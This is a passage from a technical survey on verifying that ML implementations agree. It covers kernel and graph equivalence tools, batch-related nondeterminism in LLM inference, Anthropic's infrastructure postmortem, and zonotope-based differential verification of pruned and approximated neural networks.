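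Some plans include deliberate approximations, such as restricting which machines a token may be sent to. Users can declare these, and TrainVerify replaces each one with the exact version of that step before checking the plan. The proof covers the rest of the plan but not the approximations, and it assumes that the kernels are correct.

### Two libraries for one model

Hugging Face's Transformers library provides reference implementations of many open models, and vLLM provides faster ones. The two libraries often use different operations and store the same weights in different layouts. The tool Emerge, which *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* describes, compares them in much the same way as SAT sweeping compares circuits. It runs both graphs on the same input, looks for intermediate tensors with nearly equal values, tries to justify each match, merges the tensors and works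 its way to the output. To justify a match it derives rules such as

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

Both sides multiply an input a by weights and add constants b. They differ only in the order of their arguments and in whether the weight matrix has its rows and columns swapped.

A circuit checker merges two signals only after proving them equivalent, but Emerge doesn't always require a proof. It uses an SMT solver to prove the rules about simple arithmetic and rearranged tensors. For softmax, matrix multiplication and kernels whose contents it can't analyze, it only tries random inputs. An "equivalent" verdict may therefore depend on random tests at several points.

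The check took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones, which developers confirmed. In one new case, vLLM's version of the first Qwen model lacked a scaling step that applies only when the input exceeds the model's base context length, so no test with short prompts could have revealed it. Emerge has a similar weakness, since two of the three known bugs it missed were in branches that its inputs never reached.

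### Kernels as formulas

Engineers rewrite kernels for each new chip and number format, and they increasingly have language models do it. The usual check is differential testing on random tensors, with a tolerance for rounding.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, run both kernels on symbols instead, so that each output becomes a formula. One of their examples is softmax. A simple kernel computes

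exp(x₁) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The kernel in FlashAttention, a fast method for a language model's attention layers, subtracts the largest input M from every exponent so that the numbers don't get too large:

exp(x₁ − M) / (exp(x₁ − M) + … + exp(xₙ − M))

The factor exp(−M) cancels, so the formulas are equal, although rounding makes the computed results differ slightly. Driscoll and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether two formulas are equal when both are sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. Their tool, Volta, decided each of their benchmarks in under three minutes. It also reports data races, in which threads use the same memory in no fixed order. But Volta compares only one block of threads from each kernel, and it can't handle kernels that divide the work between blocks differently.

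Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, extended the approach to whole kernels and tried it on 2,408 of them from production code. One known bug was in a vLLM kernel that encodes word positions by rotating pairs of numbers. For one model it paired x₁ with x₃ instead of x₂:

reference: c·x₁ − s·x₂

copy: c·x₁ − s·x₃

The difference is s(x₂ − x₃), and s = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 is a counterexample.

Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and developers or other contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. Vu and Tan judge that differential testing would catch only 47 of the 82, even if it could try every possible input tensor. The other bugs involve leftover data in memory, writes outside the output, the timing of threads, or errors smaller than the tolerance.

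Six bugs were of the last type. One kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a tiny constant, and later recovers v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel computes 1/r² + ε, which is too large by 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, it returns 1.00002. A test with a tolerance loose enough for ordinary rounding can easily miss this error, but comparing the two formulas makes it plain.

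RACER proved 1,698 of the kernels equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. It did not run another 499, for reasons such as unsupported instructions. Each proof holds only for particular tensor sizes and launch settings. On a sample of 40 equivalent kernels, the average check took six seconds.

### Random tests that give a bound

Random testing can also provide a guarantee if the arithmetic is suitable. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for faster versions of parts of a neural network and has to reject wrong candidates quickly. The program runs the original and the candidate on random whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number p. These remainders form a *finite field*, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without rounding.

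Suppose the reference computes (x + y)² and the copy computes x² + y². The results differ by 2xy. If p = 7, this difference is zero for only 13 of the 49 possible pairs (x, y), those in which x or y is zero. A random test therefore misses the mistake about 27% of the time (13/49). If p = 227, a random test misses it about 0.9% of the time (453/51,529), and three independent tests all miss it about seven times in ten million.

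The general rule is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. A polynomial of degree d that is not zero modulo p equals zero on at most a fraction d/p of all inputs. With one variable, this is the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. If p is large, two different polynomials of low degree therefore differ on almost every input, whereas two circuits can differ on just one of four billion input patterns. The choice of prime also matters, because a difference of 227xy is zero on every input modulo 227.

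Wu and colleagues extend the method to division and exponentials, which attention requires. The bound is weaker there. If the difference between the two programs has k exponential terms, a single test may miss it with a probability close to 1 − 1/k, and the number of tests needed for an error probability of δ grows in proportion to

k · ln(1/δ)

For k = 10 and δ = one in a million, this expression is about 138. But during its search, Mirage runs only one test, with p = 227 and a second prime, q = 113, for the exponents. The theorem also requires dk⁴ to be less than q, which fails as soon as k reaches 4. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover much of the search as implemented. Wu and colleagues never saw a wrong candidate pass, and they planned a full check of the winning candidate. The method also excludes ReLU, because the remainders can't be consistently divided into positive and negative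 numbers.

### Why the same weights can give different text

All of these methods leave rounding out, but real hardware rounds after nearly every operation, and so the result of a sum depends on its order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line the 0.1 disappears, because in standard 64-bit arithmetic neighboring numbers around 10²⁰ are more than 16,000 apart.

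Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that kernels split long sums differently for different batch sizes. The logits for a prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers changes in batch size the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers.

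*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Zhu, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The computed numbers change much more often than the answers do. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares one row of a matrix product at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. With NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, the row's bits differed from the single-request result at eleven of the twelve sizes, presumably all except the batch of one.

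Estimates of what batch invariance costs vary enormously:

- In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.
- *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard version.
- With the kernels in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, the cost was much lower. Re-tuning for each batch size was only 2 to 9% faster at a batch size of 32 on two types of GPU, and 5 to 25% faster at 16 or below.

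These figures measure different things, but kernel design clearly matters a lot. *CoRun* mostly avoids special kernels by padding every batch to the same size while the model generates text. This works because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of fixed shape.

Batch invariance makes a model's outputs consistent only on one setup. A different chip or a new kernel may still add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the outputs.

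### Setting a threshold

A model's *noise floor* is how much its outputs differ across repeated runs or machines. Anyone testing new software has to measure this first, because otherwise they can't tell whether 0.3% of tokens changing is a lot.

One simple procedure compares two runs on the same fixed texts, as in teacher forcing, and counts the positions where their top-ranked tokens differ. The tester first runs the reference 38 times, under its normal range of batch sizes and machines, and splits the runs into 19 pairs. Suppose the share of positions that differ ranges from 0.20% to 0.41% across these pairs. The tester then compares a run of the copy with a new run of the reference. If the copy behaves exactly like the reference, all 20 results come from the same distribution, so the new one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. Flagging the copy only when its result exceeds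 0.41% therefore gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Using the highest share from 99 pairs of reference runs as the threshold would reduce that limit to 1%.

The choice of reference runs matters as much as the arithmetic. If the runs all use one machine and one batch size, the floor may be zero, and then almost any new chip will fail. If one of the machines is faulty, the floor will be too high, and a copy with the same fault may pass.

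An average over many texts can also hide a rare fault. If a bug changes 0.05% of tokens, the total may well stay under 0.41%. Repeating individual prompts helps reveal such faults. If the reference outputs an unusual token in one run out of 100 and the copy outputs it in 20 out of 20, noise is not a plausible explanation. Where batch-invariant kernels reduce the noise floor to zero, a single changed bit is evidence that something else has changed.

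### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company attributes the faults in Claude's answers that August and September entirely to infrastructure.

The longest-running fault, which began on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ.

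Another fault was a wrong setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. Anthropic reverted the setting on September 2.

The third fault was a miscompilation. The servers used an approximate method to quickly shortlist the most probable next tokens. Anthropic had rewritten this code because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, and the steps sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable. The rewrite removed a workaround that had been hiding a bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's chips. The approximate method then returned the wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the rollback to September 4 for Haiku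 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3.

Translation validation is designed to catch compiler bugs like this one. But a kernel proof over exact numbers could easily have missed the earlier disagreement between 16-bit and 32-bit steps. Volta, for example, treats converting a number between formats as leaving its value unchanged.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the reports look contradictory, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Simple arithmetic suggests a further reason. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a benchmark score by about 0.8 points at most. On a test with 1,000 independent questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is already

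√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points. Comparing individual answers with those of a deployment known to work would have been more sensitive, but only if the test requests had gone through the same routing as the users' requests.

Anthropic replaced the approximate selection with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

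## How to prove that two neural networks agree

Compression changes a network's weights, so the reference and the compressed copy no longer use the same formula. A proof can usually show only that their outputs stay within a tolerance epsilon of each other, or that both networks rank the same output first. It covers every input in a stated region, such as all images that differ from a given picture by at most a few brightness levels per pixel.

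### A miter for neural networks

Circuit designers compare two circuits by joining them into a miter, and the same construction works for networks. Stacking the first network's first-layer weight matrix on top of the second's gives a single layer that feeds the same input to both networks. Each later pair of layers becomes one layer whose matrix has the first network's weights in the top left corner, the second's in the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere, so the two networks don't mix. A final layer subtracts one set of outputs from the other. The result is an ordinary network, the *product network*, whose outputs are the differences fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x). If all the differences stay between −ε and ε on the whole region, the two networks are epsilon-equivalent there.

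Any verifier for single networks can in principle check a product network. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) checked product networks with two of the strongest verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool in the field's 2024 competition, and Marabou was the fastest that needs no graphics processor.

One way to get an exact answer is a *mixed-integer program*, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU unit's input x lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The output y = ReLU(x) then satisfies four linear conditions:

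y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

The variable a must be 0 or 1. If a = 0, the conditions force y = 0 and x ≤ 0. If a = 1, they force y = x and x ≥ 0. Everything else in the two networks is linear, so a solver can search for the largest difference between their outputs and return an input where it occurs.

The mixed-integer encoding needs one yes-or-no variable for every unit that could be either active or inactive, so k such units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. MILPEquiv, a tool from 2020, uses this encoding. Teuber and colleagues tested it on 306 problems involving small aircraft networks, with a two-minute limit on each, and it certified equivalence in 16 of them.

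### Why separate bounds are too loose

Faster verifiers work through the network layer by layer and compute an interval for each unit that contains every value the unit can take. Subtracting two networks' intervals can greatly overestimate how much their outputs differ. Suppose the reference computes ReLU(x) and the copy computes ReLU(1.01x), with x between −1 and 1. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01. But the reference's output lies in [0, 1] and the copy's in [0, 1.01], so subtracting these intervals only shows that the difference is at most 1.01. The intervals don't record that both networks receive the same x, so the bound allows for the reference outputting 0 while the copy outputs 1.01, which no single input can cause.

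Some verifiers keep each value as a formula in x. This solves the problem as long as the formulas are linear, because x − 1.01x is −0.01x. But ReLU isn't linear across zero, so the verifier has to approximate each network's ReLU separately, and the errors no longer cancel. Splitting the region at x = 0 helps, since both networks are linear on each side. A network with hundreds of units that switch at different places may need an enormous number of splits.

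It is better to track the difference itself. Before the ReLU, the difference is −0.01x, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A ReLU never enlarges a difference:

|ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|

After the ReLU, the difference is therefore still at most 0.01, and no splitting is necessary. This is the idea behind *differential verification*, which *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced for neural networks.

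A circuit checker immediately proves two identical circuits equal by merging duplicate gates. Paulsen and colleagues tried existing verifiers on the corresponding problem for neural networks, using a product network made from two identical copies of one network. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove the copies equal however long it ran. ReluDiff proved them equal in less than a second.

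### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff pairs each unit in the reference with the unit at the same position in the copy. Its forward pass computes bounds on the difference between the paired units, starting at the input, where the difference is zero. If the bounds at the output are too loose, the tool checks a fixed number of sample inputs for a counterexample. It then divides the input region and repeats the forward pass on each part. It chooses where to divide using a backward pass that compares the two networks' gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the output.

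One of the paper's examples compares a network with two inputs and four hidden units to a copy with all weights rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately shows that the copy's output minus the reference's lies between −25.76 and 22.93. Analyzing the product network narrows this only to between −21.36 and 19.13. ReluDiff's first forward pass gives a range of −0.53 to 6.81.

Paulsen and colleagues then tested ReluDiff on 842 claims about networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and the recognition of human activities. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and no other tool proved more than 413. Later that year, the same three researchers introduced NeuroDiff, which uses finer approximations and is faster. However, Teuber and colleagues found that NeuroDiff's program checks only one output of each network, usually the score of the predicted answer. This check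 is weaker than epsilon-equivalence, which covers all outputs.

### VeryDiff and zonotopes

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, describes sets of values with *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + G·e, where every entry of e lies between −1 and 1

The vector c is the center. Each column of the matrix G is a *generator*, a direction in which a point can move away from the center, and the matching entry of e determines how far it moves. For a single unit, this becomes

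c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

The smallest and largest possible values are c minus and plus the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|.

Zonotopes preserve relations between units that intervals lose. If one unit has the value 3 + e₁ and another has the value 1 + e₁, both vary with e₁, but their difference is always 2. Linear layers also turn zonotopes into other zonotopes without error.

A ReLU unit whose input x can be negative or positive does need an approximation. If x lies between l and u, VeryDiff replaces ReLU(x) with

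λx + μ + μ·e_new

where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2. The new variable e_new also lies between −1 and 1 and accounts for the error. For x between −1 and 1, this gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so the approximation contains all values between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. The true ReLU(x) is always among them.

VeryDiff passes three zonotopes through the layers together, one for the reference's values, one for the copy's values and one for the difference. In a linear layer, let x be the reference's values, y the copy's values and Δ = x − y. The weights and constants are W and b for the reference and W′ and b′ for the copy. The new difference is

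(Wx + b) − (W′y + b′) = WΔ + (W − W′)y + (b − b′)

Without constants, the new difference between the networks is the old difference times the reference's weights, plus the difference in weights times the copy's values. Suppose the reference has value x = 2.00 and weight W = 3, and the copy has value y = 1.99 and weight W′ = 3.01. The formula gives 3 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1.99 = 0.0101, which equals the difference computed directly, 6 − 5.9899. This step adds no approximation error.

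At a ReLU layer, VeryDiff looks at each pair of units. A unit is *on* if its input is positive everywhere in the region, *off* if it is negative everywhere, and *unstable* if it could be either. This gives nine cases:

| Reference's unit | Copy's unit | Difference after the ReLU | New error term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
| on | on | x − y, as before | no |
| on | off | x | no |
| off | on | −y | no |
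| unstable | off | ReLU(x) | no |
| off | unstable | −ReLU(y) | no |
| unstable | on | (x − y) + max(0, −x) | yes |
| on | unstable | (x − y) − max(0, −y) | yes |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and x − y | yes |

When one unit is unstable and the other is off, VeryDiff reuses the approximation of ReLU(x) or ReLU(y) it has already computed for the unstable unit. Both units being unstable is probably the most common source of new error in a lightly compressed copy, because two nearly equal units tend to be unstable together. In that case, if the old difference Δ lies between −d and d, VeryDiff bounds the new difference between Δ/2 − d/2 and Δ/2 + d/2. This range always contains 0, Δ and everything between them.

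In the example with ReLU(x) and ReLU(1.01x), x is e₁ and the difference before the ReLU is −0.01e₁. Afterwards it becomes

−0.005e₁ + 0.005e₄

which lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Subtracting the two networks' own zonotopes instead gives a range from −0.51 to 0.505. That is tighter than the intervals were, since both zonotopes contain e₁, but each network has a separate error variable and these don't cancel. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example with two identical networks, where subtraction yields −1 to 1 and tracking yields exactly 0.

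After the last layer, VeryDiff certifies the region if the bounds on every output difference are small enough. Otherwise, it cuts the region in half along one input and checks both halves. To choose the input, it estimates how much each one widens the bounds, both directly and by making units unstable. VeryDiff is sound for networks that use exact arithmetic. It splits only inputs, not individual ReLU units, so Teuber and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

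### Results on pruned networks

Teuber and colleagues tested epsilon-equivalence on two sets of pruned networks. The aircraft set contains 306 queries about 45 networks that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs. Pruning removed 5 to 30% of its units, and epsilon was 0.05. The digit set contains 701 queries about a classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units. Pruning removed 5% of the units, and epsilon was 1. Each digit query starts from a real image and either lets every pixel change within a limit, which ranges from 3 to 6 brightness levels across queries, or lets 15 to 24 chosen pixels take any value.

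| Tool | Aircraft: certified | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: certified | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7 of the first 400 | 28 of the first 400 |

NNEquiv is the program from the 2021 work on geometric path enumeration. All tools ran on a single processor thread with a two-minute limit per query.

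VeryDiff settled all but three of the aircraft queries, but tracking differences contributed almost nothing to its lead there. When Teuber and colleagues switched the tracking off and subtracted the two zonotopes instead, the tool still certified 149 aircraft queries, while the number of certified digit queries fell from 352 to 23. This is likely because the aircraft networks have only five inputs, so a few rounds of halving make the region small enough that most units stay either on or off throughout it. The digit networks have 784 inputs, so halving the region along one input at a time makes little progress, and the first bounds already have to be tight.

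Tracking also helped with retrained copies. In another digit set, pruning removed 21% or 51% of the weights, and further training restored the accuracy. VeryDiff certified 484 of 3,200 queries with tracking and 106 without it.

The best tool for proving equivalence may not be the best for finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples on the digits and VeryDiff found 62, a difference Teuber and colleagues attribute to α,β-CROWN's techniques for attacking a network directly. A customer could therefore reasonably run both tools. Marabou returned 13 supposed counterexamples in cases where every other tool had certified equivalence. Running both networks on the input exposes this kind of error, but an error in a certificate is much harder to notice.

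The comparison between VeryDiff and NeuroDiff used the weaker claim about a single output. VeryDiff certified 169 aircraft queries, compared with 121 for NeuroDiff, and 457 digit queries, compared with 410. On queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speedup over NeuroDiff was 43x for the aircraft networks and 4.5x for the digit networks.

### Why tracking differences doesn't help prove the same winner

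VeryDiff proves Top-1 equivalence by solving a linear optimization problem for each pair of a possible winner k and a rival j. Each problem maximizes the copy's score for j minus its score for k, assuming that k wins in the reference and that the two networks differ by no more than the tracked difference. If the maximum is zero or less for every pair, both networks pick the same winner for every input in the region. A digit classifier with ten outputs requires 90 such problems.

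Tight bounds on the difference don't make this easier. Suppose VeryDiff has proved that no score changes by more than 0.01. If k leads j by some margin in the reference, its lead in the copy is smaller by at most 0.02. On inputs where the reference's margin is almost zero, k could therefore trail j by nearly 0.02 in the copy, so the proof fails. Tightening the bound to 0.0001 doesn't solve the problem, because margins near a decision border can be even smaller. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every method that tracks differences, whether or not it uses zonotopes.

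In tests, tracking reduced the number of Top-1 certificates from 1,433 to 1,401 on the retrained digit networks and from 895 to 885 on the others. Computing the extra zonotope left less time to split the region.

On a large region, Top-1 equivalence is usually false. Pruning moves the reference's decision boundaries at least slightly, and an input between the old boundary and the new one is a counterexample. A customer may not care about these inputs, since the reference scores the two answers almost equally.

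### Requiring agreement only where the reference is confident

*Delta-Top-1 equivalence* requires the same winner only on inputs where the reference's highest softmax probability is at least δ, with δ no lower than 0.5. The copy's own confidence doesn't matter. To use this condition in a linear problem, VeryDiff has to express it in terms of logits. If answer i has a probability of at least δ, every other answer j has at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), so

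zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln( δ / (1 − δ) )

For δ = 0.9, the threshold is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the winner's logit in the reference leads every other logit by at least that much. If VeryDiff can show that no logit changes by more than 1.09, the lead shrinks by at most 2.18 and the winner stays the same. Bounds that were too loose to prove plain Top-1 equivalence can therefore be tight enough here. At δ = 0.5, the threshold is ln 1 = 0, so the original difficulty returns because the winner is no longer guaranteed a positive lead.

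With two possible answers, this logit condition is exactly the same as the confidence condition. With more, it also admits some less confident inputs. If there are five answers and the winner leads each of the other four by exactly ln 9, its probability is

9 / (9 + 4) ≈ 0.69

VeryDiff then has to prove agreement on such inputs too, although the definition doesn't require it. The certificate remains sound, but the tool may fail to certify a copy that meets the definition, or may report a counterexample where the reference's confidence was below 0.9.

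Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that sort the sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. Networks there have to respond within strict time limits, so pruning is attractive. They checked 40 pruned and retrained copies, each with five sizes of input region and eight values of δ, making 1,600 queries. With a limit of ten minutes per query, VeryDiff certified 77 and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On queries that both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5.

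VeryDiff found a real counterexample for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries, partly because some copies were badly damaged. One network's accuracy fell from 74.78% to 36.85% after it lost half its units, even with further training. Some of the certificates are also weak. For three networks, both tools proved agreement only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which excludes every input where the reference's confidence is below 99.99999%. A customer who receives such a certificate should measure how much ordinary traffic reaches the threshold, because if none does, the claim would hold on that traffic for any copy.

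Tracking differences again affected speed more than the number of queries certified. VeryDiff certified 73 of these queries without tracking. For one lightly pruned network, it proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds with tracking, whereas without tracking it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits.

Tracking helps more when the two networks' weights are more similar. On networks that classify rice grains, the median speedup from tracking was more than 100-fold when the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20, and the speedup declined as the differences grew. For copies that were only pruned, VeryDiff certified 236 queries with tracking and 200 without. For copies that also went through five rounds of retraining, the counts were 347 and 339.

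### Rounded values and replaced activation functions

Quantization can round the values a network passes between layers as well as its weights. The update formula already covers rounded weights, since they are a difference between W and W′, but rounding the values between layers can make small differences larger. If a layer rounds to whole numbers, 0.49 becomes 0 and 0.51 becomes 1, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1. A checker for quantized copies has to account for this at each rounding step.

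Zhang, Song and Sun built QEBVerif in 2023 to check quantized networks against their originals. Teuber and colleagues describe it as sound and complete for quantized networks but not directly applicable to the other networks they studied. They left quantized networks out of their tests because existing equivalence tools, including their own, do not handle rounding rigorously.

A copy may also use different activation functions. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run on encrypted data, so that the company operating the server never sees a customer's inputs. The encryption scheme can only add, multiply and shift lists of numbers, so the copy must replace each activation function with a polynomial. The question is how much its outputs can differ from the original's.

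If p is the polynomial and σ the original function, the new difference splits into two parts:

p(x) − σ(y) = [p(x) − σ(x)] + [σ(x) − σ(y)]

The first part is the polynomial's error, which Kern and colleagues bound in advance. The second part depends on the old difference and the slope of σ. Kern and colleagues added a step of this kind to VeryDiff.

A polynomial is accurate only within a chosen range and grows rapidly outside it, which can make the encrypted result unreadable. Engineers usually choose the range by looking at sample data. For one digit classifier, 5.18% of the digits in another collection fell outside a range chosen this way. For a classifier of small photographs, Kern and colleagues could push 46.7% of images out of range with slight rotations and noise. They then used a verifier to compute ranges that hold for every permitted input, and the overflows disappeared.

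The table compares the proven bounds on the output difference with the range of outputs on real data. GELU resembles ReLU but is smooth, so it is easier to approximate with a polynomial.

| Network | Activation function | Outputs on real data | Proven bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 units | ReLU | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 units | GELU | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 |
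| Digits, 6 layers of 256 units | ReLU | −39.4 to 25.2 | 9.34 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 units | GELU | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 |
| Photographs, about 3,100 units | ReLU | −13.3 to 16.4 | 111.40 |
| Photographs, about 3,100 units | GELU | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 |

The bounds for the GELU digit networks are tight enough to be useful. The bound of 111.40 for the ReLU photograph network is several times the range of its outputs, so it rules out almost nothing. The actual differences are probably far smaller, since the copy's accuracy was 76.31% and the original's was 76.30%.

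### Splitting on the difference between paired units

When bounds are too loose, a verifier can split on a ReLU unit instead of an input. It then handles the unit's on and off cases separately and no longer has to approximate the unit in either. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called SABRE that splits on the difference between two paired units.

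Suppose the difference before a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The difference afterwards always lies between zero and the old difference. But a verifier that has to enclose all cases between two straight lines will allow a new difference of up to 0.005 even when the old one is zero. SABRE splits this into two problems:

- If the old difference is positive, the new one lies between 0 and the old one.
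- If it is negative, the new one lies between the old one and 0.

Both ranges have straight edges, so the extra room disappears. Some uncertainty remains because the new difference also depends on whether each unit is on, so SABRE is incomplete.

Each split doubles the work for that part of the problem, so the choice of pair matters. Trying every pair would take too long, so SABRE estimates how much splitting each pair would tighten the output bound and picks the pair with the largest estimate. It computes these estimates from the Lagrangian dual, a related optimization problem in which each pair contributes a separate term to the bound.

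Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems and report that it solved more of them, and faster, than methods that split individual units. But all of these problems concern the robustness of a single network, meaning whether it can give very different outputs for two slightly different inputs. In the update formula, W and W′ are then equal and the input difference is nonzero, whereas for a modified copy the inputs are equal and the weights differ. SABRE's way of splitting could also be useful there, since the ReLU step is the same, but these results don't show how well it would work.

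Methods for proving that two networks agree can be adapted, with some care, to prove that a single network is robust, because the two problems are similar. Athavale and colleagues did this with VeryDiff and handled up to 500 ReLU units in a wide network, where the previous method had managed 15. They first had to change how VeryDiff represents inputs. Robustness compares a network's outputs on different inputs, but VeryDiff gives both networks the same input variables. Without the change, it would have left out every pair of different inputs, and the proofs would have been unsound.

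### Paired units and matched circuit signals

SAT sweeping also compares the internal signals of two systems, but it merges signals as it proves them equal, so the problem shrinks during the proof. Paired units in neural networks usually have only approximately equal values, so a verifier can't merge them and has to carry their difference into the next layer.

A neural verifier, by contrast, doesn't have to search for pairs, because it matches units by position. If pruning has removed units, VeryDiff fills the gaps with rows of zeros. If two paired units turn out to be very different, the proof is still valid, as it is when a match in a circuit goes unproven, but the bounds are looser from that layer on.

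Matching by position fails if someone has reordered the units. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. But the paired units can then have completely different values, and the verifier has to handle large weight differences even though the networks behave identically. A checker could first look for the original order by running both networks on random inputs and matching the units whose values agree most closely, much as sweeping finds its candidates. A bad match would make the check slower and less precise but could not lead to a false certificate. If the copy has a different number of layers, as when a supplier trains a smaller network from scratch to imitate the reference, there may be no sensible pairs, and the checker has to use the product network instead.

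## Where proofs about neural networks fail

VeryDiff left 287 of 701 queries unsettled in tests on a pruned digit classifier with only 200 hidden units. More computing time would settle some of them, but it would not remove other obstacles, and a customer who receives a certificate of equivalence needs to know about those too.

### Hard in the worst case

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample to epsilon-equivalence is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. With that list fixed, both networks are linear, and a linear program quickly shows whether they can differ by too much. (The 2021 proof used the offending input itself as evidence,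 a subtle flaw for which the later paper describes a repair.)

Proving that no counterexample exists is the opposite of finding one, so it is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every equivalent pair of networks, and most theorists believe none exists.

NP-complete problems are also at least as hard as everything else in NP. The usual way to prove this is to translate a known hard problem into the new one. The known problem here is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can evaluate these clauses, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

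not q = 1 − q

q₁ or q₂ or q₃ = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If there are n clauses, their values add up to n only when all of them are true. But a network also accepts fractions as inputs, and setting every variable to 0.5 would make every clause come out as 1. The construction therefore adds units that compute

η − x + ReLU(2x − 1)

for each input x between 0 and 1, where η is a small positive number. The result is positive only if x is within η of 0 or 1. The formula thus has a solution exactly when the network has an input for which all these results are positive and the clauses add up to nearly n.

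That is an ordinary verification question about whether some input to a single network N produces an output that meets certain linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues turn it into an equivalence question by using N as the reference and adding units to a copy of N. The added units encode the conditions, so that the two networks' outputs differ by epsilon or more on some input exactly when N can meet the conditions. A fast method for checking epsilon-equivalence would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP. For top-1 equivalence, they first had to show that verification remains hard when all the conditions are strict inequalities, because a rival answer must score strictly higher to count as a counterexample.

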